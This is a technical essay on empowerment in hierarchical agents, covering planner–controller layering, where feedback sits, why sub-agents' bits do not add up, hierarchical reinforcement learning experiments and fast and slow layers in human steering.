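| Agent | Ticks | Decisions | Endpoint | Path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses every tick | 12 | 12 | 4.64 bits | 19.02 bits |
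| Chooses every 4 ticks and repeats its move | 12 | 3 | 2.81 bits | 4.75 bits |
| Chooses every 4 ticks and repeats its move | 48 | 12 | 4.64 bits | 19.02 bits |
| Names a cell up to 4 away every 4 ticks | 12 | 3 | 4.64 bits | 9.51 bits |

Over the same clock time, an agent that chooses four times as often has exactly four times the path value. Its endpoint value is 1.84 bits higher at 12 ticks, and this gap approaches 2 bits (log₂ 4) as the horizon grows.

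With 12 decisions each, the two agents have equal values on both measures, although the slow one can get 48 cells away and the fast one only 12. Empowerment counts outcomes and ignores how far apart they are, so comparing the agents by number of decisions hides this difference. It also hides the extra time the slow agent takes. Its 12 decisions last 48 ticks, in which the fast agent could reach 97 cells, or 6.60 bits.

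The last row shows a planner with a controller. The planner can choose any of the nine cells within four steps as a subgoal, and the controller walks there by a fixed route. Three decisions are enough to reach all 25 cells that the fast agent can reach, so the planner recovers the full endpoint value. It recovers only half of the path value because it doesn't choose the routes between subgoals. The loss from planning slowly therefore depends on the range of subgoals the planner can choose from, as well as on how often it chooses.

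### Where the feedback is

In the stone crossing from earlier, an agent must step on the sound stone in each pair to reach one of eight rooms. Suppose the planner names a room before the agent sets out, and the controller chooses the stones. With three pairs, the planner's empowerment is 3 bits if the controller looks at each pair, and 0.375 bits if it guesses. If the controller finds the sound stone in each pair 90 percent of the time, the agent gets across with probability 0.73 and the planner's empowerment is 2.19 bits. These differences come from the controller, since the planner makes the same single choice in all three cases.

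A planner may choose among fixed action sequences, as in the method of Jung and colleagues, which the controller carries out without using observations, or among reactive skills, which let the controller respond to what it observes as it acts. In both cases the planner may fix its whole plan in advance, so knowing that a planner is open-loop is not enough to tell how much feedback the system uses.

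A longer crossing shows how much the level of the feedback matters. Suppose it has twelve pairs of stones. A planner looks only at every fourth pair and picks the stone there, while a blind controller guesses at the other nine.

| Who reacts | Chance of getting across | Planner's empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1/4,096 | 0.0007 bits |
| The planner, at every fourth pair | 1/512 | 0.006 bits |
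| The controller, at every pair | 1 | 3 bits |

Feedback at the slow level hardly helps here because most of the danger comes and goes between two of the planner's looks.

An open-loop sequence of reactive skills has feedback only at the fast level, so it can correct errors within a skill but not the choice of the wrong skill. Suppose two trails lead from the far bank to the rooms, and one has collapsed, so an agent that takes it slides back into the river and stays there. Either trail is equally likely to be the collapsed one, and the agent can see the damage only from the far bank. If the planner fixes the sequence "cross, take the left trail, enter room five" in advance, the controller handles every stone, but the agent still takes the collapsed trail half the time, and its empowerment is 1.5 bits. If the planner picks the trail after the agent has crossed, empowerment returns to 3 bits.

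The controller's own empowerment can mislead in a different way. If its horizon ends while the agent is still on the stones, it can bring about only two outcomes, staying dry or falling in, so its empowerment is 1 bit. That value would be the same whether the far bank held eight rooms, a thousand, or a bare wall. A controller that sought high empowerment over this horizon would prefer a meadow where it could go three ways, which is worth 1.58 bits, and would never take the agent across. Only a longer horizon, such as the planner's, includes what lies beyond the river.

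### Why the bits do not add up

Two small examples show that the sum of the sub-agents' empowerment values can be higher or lower than the empowerment of the whole system.

In a stairwell with two switches, either switch flips the same lamp. Each sub-agent controls one switch, and the outcome is whether the lamp is on. In a vault with two keys, the door opens only if both sub-agents turn their keys. One sub-agent's empowerment depends on the other as follows:

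| What the other sub-agent does | Two switches | Two keys |
|---|---|---|
| Never acts | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Always acts | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Acts half the time, unseen | 0 bits | 0.32 bits |
| Acts half the time, and its choice is known | 1 bit | 0.5 bits |

In both cases, the pair has 1 bit of empowerment because there are only two outcomes. With the switches, each sub-agent has 1 bit given the other's choice, so adding their individual values gives 2 bits. With the keys, each has zero while the other is idle, so the sum is zero.

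Capdepuy models two agents that act at the same time as a multiple-access channel, the communication engineer's model of several senders who share one receiver. Its table p(r|a,b) gives the probability of each outcome r for each pair of actions a and b. For any particular behavior of the two agents, the information from both actions splits into

I(A,B;R) = I(A;R) + I(B;R) + synergy, where synergy = I(A;B|R) − I(A;B)

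If both agents flip their switches at random, neither action alone gives any information about the lamp, so the first two terms are zero and the synergy is 1 bit. If each agent has its own lamp, the terms are 1, 1 and 0 bits, so adding the individual values gives the correct total. If the second agent then copies the first, each action still gives 1 bit, but it is the same bit, so the synergy is −1 bit and the total is 1 bit.

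The chain rule gives another split, I(A;R) + I(B;R|A), which always adds up to the total but depends on which agent we list first. With random switches, it assigns zero to the first agent and the whole bit to the other, so we can't use it to measure each agent's share of the control.

Even if the controller always obeys the planner, their separate maxima don't add up to the maximum for the whole system. On the line over 12 ticks, the planner that names cells has a path value of 9.51 bits. The controller has up to 12.74 bits if it may pick its own route to each subgoal, because the planner might ask it to return to its starting cell every time, and 19 four-tick routes do that. The sum is 22.25 bits, but together they can produce only 3¹² paths, or 19.02 bits. They can't both reach their maxima at once, because the planner does best by naming all nine cells equally often, while the controller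 does best if the planner always names the starting cell.

Sub-agents can also gain from coordination. Suppose the planner unlocks one of eight doors and the controller walks to one of them, and the agent gets in only if the two match. Without a message, they do best when both choose at random between the same two doors. The agent then ends up in each of those two rooms a quarter of the time and in the hall half the time, which gives 1.5 bits. If the planner tells the controller which door it has unlocked, the pair can reliably bring about any of nine outcomes, the eight rooms and the hall, which gives 3.17 bits.

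Capdepuy tested many channels with two actions per agent and four outcomes, and conjectured that coordinating the actions can at most double the capacity. The gain reached that limit in a channel where the agents' common choice happens if they agree and the outcome is random if they disagree. Independent agents have 0.5 bits together in this channel, and coordinated agents have 1 bit. The example with eight doors shows that the limit doesn't extend to agents with more actions.

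Coordination can also divide control between agents without increasing the total. With the two switches, the agents can use a common signal to take turns, so that one holds still while the other chooses. Capdepuy found that both agents can then send 0.5 bits each per step, which independent agents can't do, but the total is still 1 bit.

Some experimental evidence suggests that having each part raise its own value is a poor way to raise everyone's. In one of Capdepuy's simulations, many agents on a grid each moved to increase their own empowerment and reached 0.53 to 0.60 bits, compared with 0.40 bits without any organization. When a search chose movement rules to give the agents high empowerment, they reached 1.38 bits with the same sensor. Agents that moved toward others often blocked them. These agents were equals that took turns, so the simulation doesn't show how a slow planner and a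 fast controller would affect each other.

### A controller that cancels commands

With two switches, control of the lamp depends on speed. Suppose the planner sets its switch first. The controller sees this and sets its own switch to match, so the lamp always stays off. The planner now has zero bits of empowerment, even though nothing in the system is random and its switch works as well as before. The controller has 1 bit, because it could have chosen either outcome. If the planner could act last, the positions would be reversed.

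Partial resistance reduces the planner's empowerment less. Suppose the controller accepts every command to keep the lamp off but cancels each command to turn it on with some probability. The planner's empowerment is 0.76 bits if that probability is 10 percent, 0.32 bits at 50 percent and 0.05 bits at 90 percent. If the controller always does the opposite of what the planner commands, the planner still has the full bit, as with the interface with swapped connections described earlier. We therefore can't tell from a planner's empowerment whether the controller is obedient.

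A delay in the controller's reaction can preserve the planner's empowerment even when the controller cancels most of the planner's effect. Suppose the planner can run a moving walkway left or right at one cell per tick, or leave it off, for four ticks, while the controller can walk at the same speed in either direction. If the controller stays idle, the agent ends at −4, 0 or 4, and the planner has 1.58 bits of empowerment. If the controller sees the direction at once, it can walk against the walkway and keep the agent at 0, which leaves the planner with 0 bits. If it reacts one tick late, the agent ends at −1, 0 or 1, and the planner has 1.58 bits again, although it moves the agent only a quarter as far. This loss of distance would reduce the planner's empowerment only if a little wind or a coarser sensor made the three outcomes hard to tell apart.

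This affects how we average the controller into the environment. In the model of the person and the robot, both choose at the same moment, so the robot's action depends only on the state. If a controller sees the current command, we need to model its response to each command separately. Averaging its actions over all commands first would hide the cancellation, just as the controller's switch would seem to flip at random if we couldn't see the planner's.

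### Experiments with layered skills

Agents built from such layers are the subject of hierarchical reinforcement learning. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025), an overview of the field, presents empowerment as one way to discover diverse skills for the higher layers to use.

*Hierarchical Empowerment* (2023) comes closest to the planner and controller above. At the lowest level, a policy learns to reach goals within a few actions. A second program learns a box-shaped region of goals around the agent. The box's score is a lower bound on the mutual information between goal and endpoint, and it rises with the size of the box and falls if the policy misses goals inside it. In one dimension, if the policy's errors are Gaussian with the standard deviation σ that the method assumes, a box of width w scores log₂(w/4.13σ) bits, so doubling the width without losing accuracy adds 1 bit.

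The next level up chooses among the goals in that box instead of among muscle movements. Each of its time steps lasts until the lower level has finished trying to reach the subgoal, so it treats the lower level as part of its environment, as the planner did. The horizon grows exponentially with the number of levels. If each policy makes at most ten decisions, one level of skills covers up to 10 ticks, two cover up to 100 and three cover up to 1,000, yet no policy has to learn a sequence of more than ten decisions.

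The experiments used a simulated ant and half-cheetah and counted only the position of the torso. The agents first learned skills without any reward, and then another policy learned to use those skills to reach given positions. In small areas, agents with a single level of skills reached the goals, while DIAYN and two other skill-learning methods did not. In larger areas, agents with two levels outperformed those with one, and agents with three outperformed those with two, often by a wide margin. The largest area was 800 by 800 units, and its farthest goals took more than 13 minutes to walk to. Earlier work had reported areas of 4 by 4 units for DIAYN and 30 by 30 for another method, which covered only part of its area. At equal precision, the 800 by 800 area would correspond to about 15 bits more than DIAYN's and 9 bits more than the other method's.

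These results show that layers help agents find skills with a long reach. Layers can't increase the true maximum, though, because any planner with a controller amounts to a policy that acts on every tick. A single-level agent that could search through all policies would do at least as well. The method also needs a simulator, and the goal region must be a box that the agent can fill, so a maze would stop the box from growing.

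*Latent-Predictive Empowerment*, later work on the same problem, removes the need for a full simulator but returns to skills that are fixed action sequences. In five test worlds it learned skill sets of 4.2 to 8.6 nats (6.1 to 12.4 bits), about as large as those of a method that had a perfect simulator. The largest set is equivalent to about 5,400 distinct skills. Four of the worlds were highly random, but the randomness only changed the background colors or moved the agent to the same position in another room, so a reactive controller would have had nothing to correct. The paper says that fixed sequences limit the method to short horizons, especially in random worlds, and leaves longer horizons to future work. It describes how a planner could use these skills but doesn't test one. Such a planner would have feedback only at the slow level.

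The two policies in *Scaling Empowered Agents*, one for seeking empowered states and one for skills, take turns instead of working at different speeds. When the only outcome that counted was a ball's position, a simulated ant learned to walk up to the ball and then use its skills to kick it in different directions. Similarly, a robot gripper moved behind some blocks before using its skills to knock them about. In a variant that trained the two policies separately, the skills were still useful from the starting state, but the state-seeking policy no longer reliably reached the blocks or the center of the ant's arena. The state-seeking policy's reward depends on how well the skills work in the states it visits.

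Božić and colleagues argue that many methods have lost this connection between time scales. In the original version of options, a slow policy could choose a new option whenever the last one ended. DIAYN instead keeps one randomly drawn option for a whole episode. This may help explain why the simulated cheetah lay on its back in various poses. If a planner had to choose another option once the cheetah was on its back, all the options would have led to much the same place and earned little reward, so training would have discouraged falling over. Božić and colleagues did not test this explanation by switching options within an episode.

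No study appears to have separately measured the empowerment of a planner and its controller in one system. *Hierarchical Empowerment* mainly reports distances from the goal, while the other experiments estimate the value of a single set of skills. The values above for the line, the crossing, the switches and the walkway were calculated rather than observed. A small simulation could test them by fixing each sub-agent's policy in turn, computing the other's empowerment, and comparing both with the value for the pair. It would have to repeat this for several fixed policies, because a single choice could make either sub-agent look powerless.

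### Fast and slow layers in human steering

People have fast and slow layers too. Mountain bikers can see a bend in the trail before they reach it, but they feel most bumps only when they hit them. Nakahira, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Diversity-enabled sweet spots in layered architectures*, turned this into a computer game in which players used a steering wheel to follow a winding trail while a motor jolted the wheel. In the researchers' account, a slow, accurate planning layer follows the trail, and a fast, inaccurate reflex layer corrects for the jolts.

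They compared the players' errors with bumps only, with bends only and with both. The error with both tended to follow the sum of the other two, with a correlation of 0.57, and a statistical test found no significant difference between them. This supports treating the layers as separate, but only moderately, because a correlation of 0.57 accounts for only about a third of the variation, and failing to find a difference doesn't prove there is none. In a second experiment, four players steered with a delayed display, with a wheel that allowed only coarse steps, or with both. The error with both was again roughly the sum of the other two, provided the error that players made with neither limitation was counted only once.

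Nakahira and colleagues explain this with a model in which a disturbance shifts the rider at each step and a control loop tries to shift the rider back. For disturbances of at most one unit, the worst-case error is at least

max(0, T) + 1/(2ᴿ − 1)

T is the loop's delay in steps, minus any advance warning, and R is the number of bits the loop can carry per step. A nerve of a given thickness can contain a few thick, fast fibers or many thin, slow ones, so a loop with a higher rate has a longer delay. In the model, R is proportional to the delay in the nerve.

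A reflex has no warning, so each step of delay adds to its error, and it does best with fast nerves that carry little information. A planner with enough warning loses nothing by being slow, so it can use slower nerves that carry more information. In one case from the range studied, R is a tenth of the nerve delay, the reflex has 10 further steps of delay, and the planner has 20 steps of warning. If bumps and bends are equally large, the lowest possible error is about 17.5 units, with a nerve delay of 4 steps for the reflex and 20 for the planner. If both must use the same kind of nerve, the lowest possible error is 19.8 units.

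Nakahira and colleagues point to a similar division in the eye. The reflex that steadies our gaze when the head moves responds in about 10 milliseconds, through a nerve with about 20,000 fibers averaging 3 micrometers across. Visual tracking takes about 100 milliseconds and uses the optic nerve, which has about a million fibers averaging 0.6 micrometers. Readers can check the difference by shaking their head while looking at a still hand, then holding their head still and moving the hand. The moving hand blurs at one or two cycles per second, but the still hand blurs only when the head shakes faster than about 20 cycles per second.

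The experiments measured steering errors, not empowerment, and R describes how much information a loop can carry, not how many outcomes it can bring about. Even if the layers' errors added up, their bits would not. Suppose a rider can aim for any position on a trail 128 centimeters wide, and planning and reflexes each add up to 1 centimeter of error in either direction. Reliable targets must then be 4 centimeters apart, which allows 32 targets, or 5 bits. Perfect reflexes would double the number of targets and add 1 bit. If the planning error were 3 centimeters instead, perfect reflexes would raise the number of targets only from 16 to 21, adding 0.4 bits.
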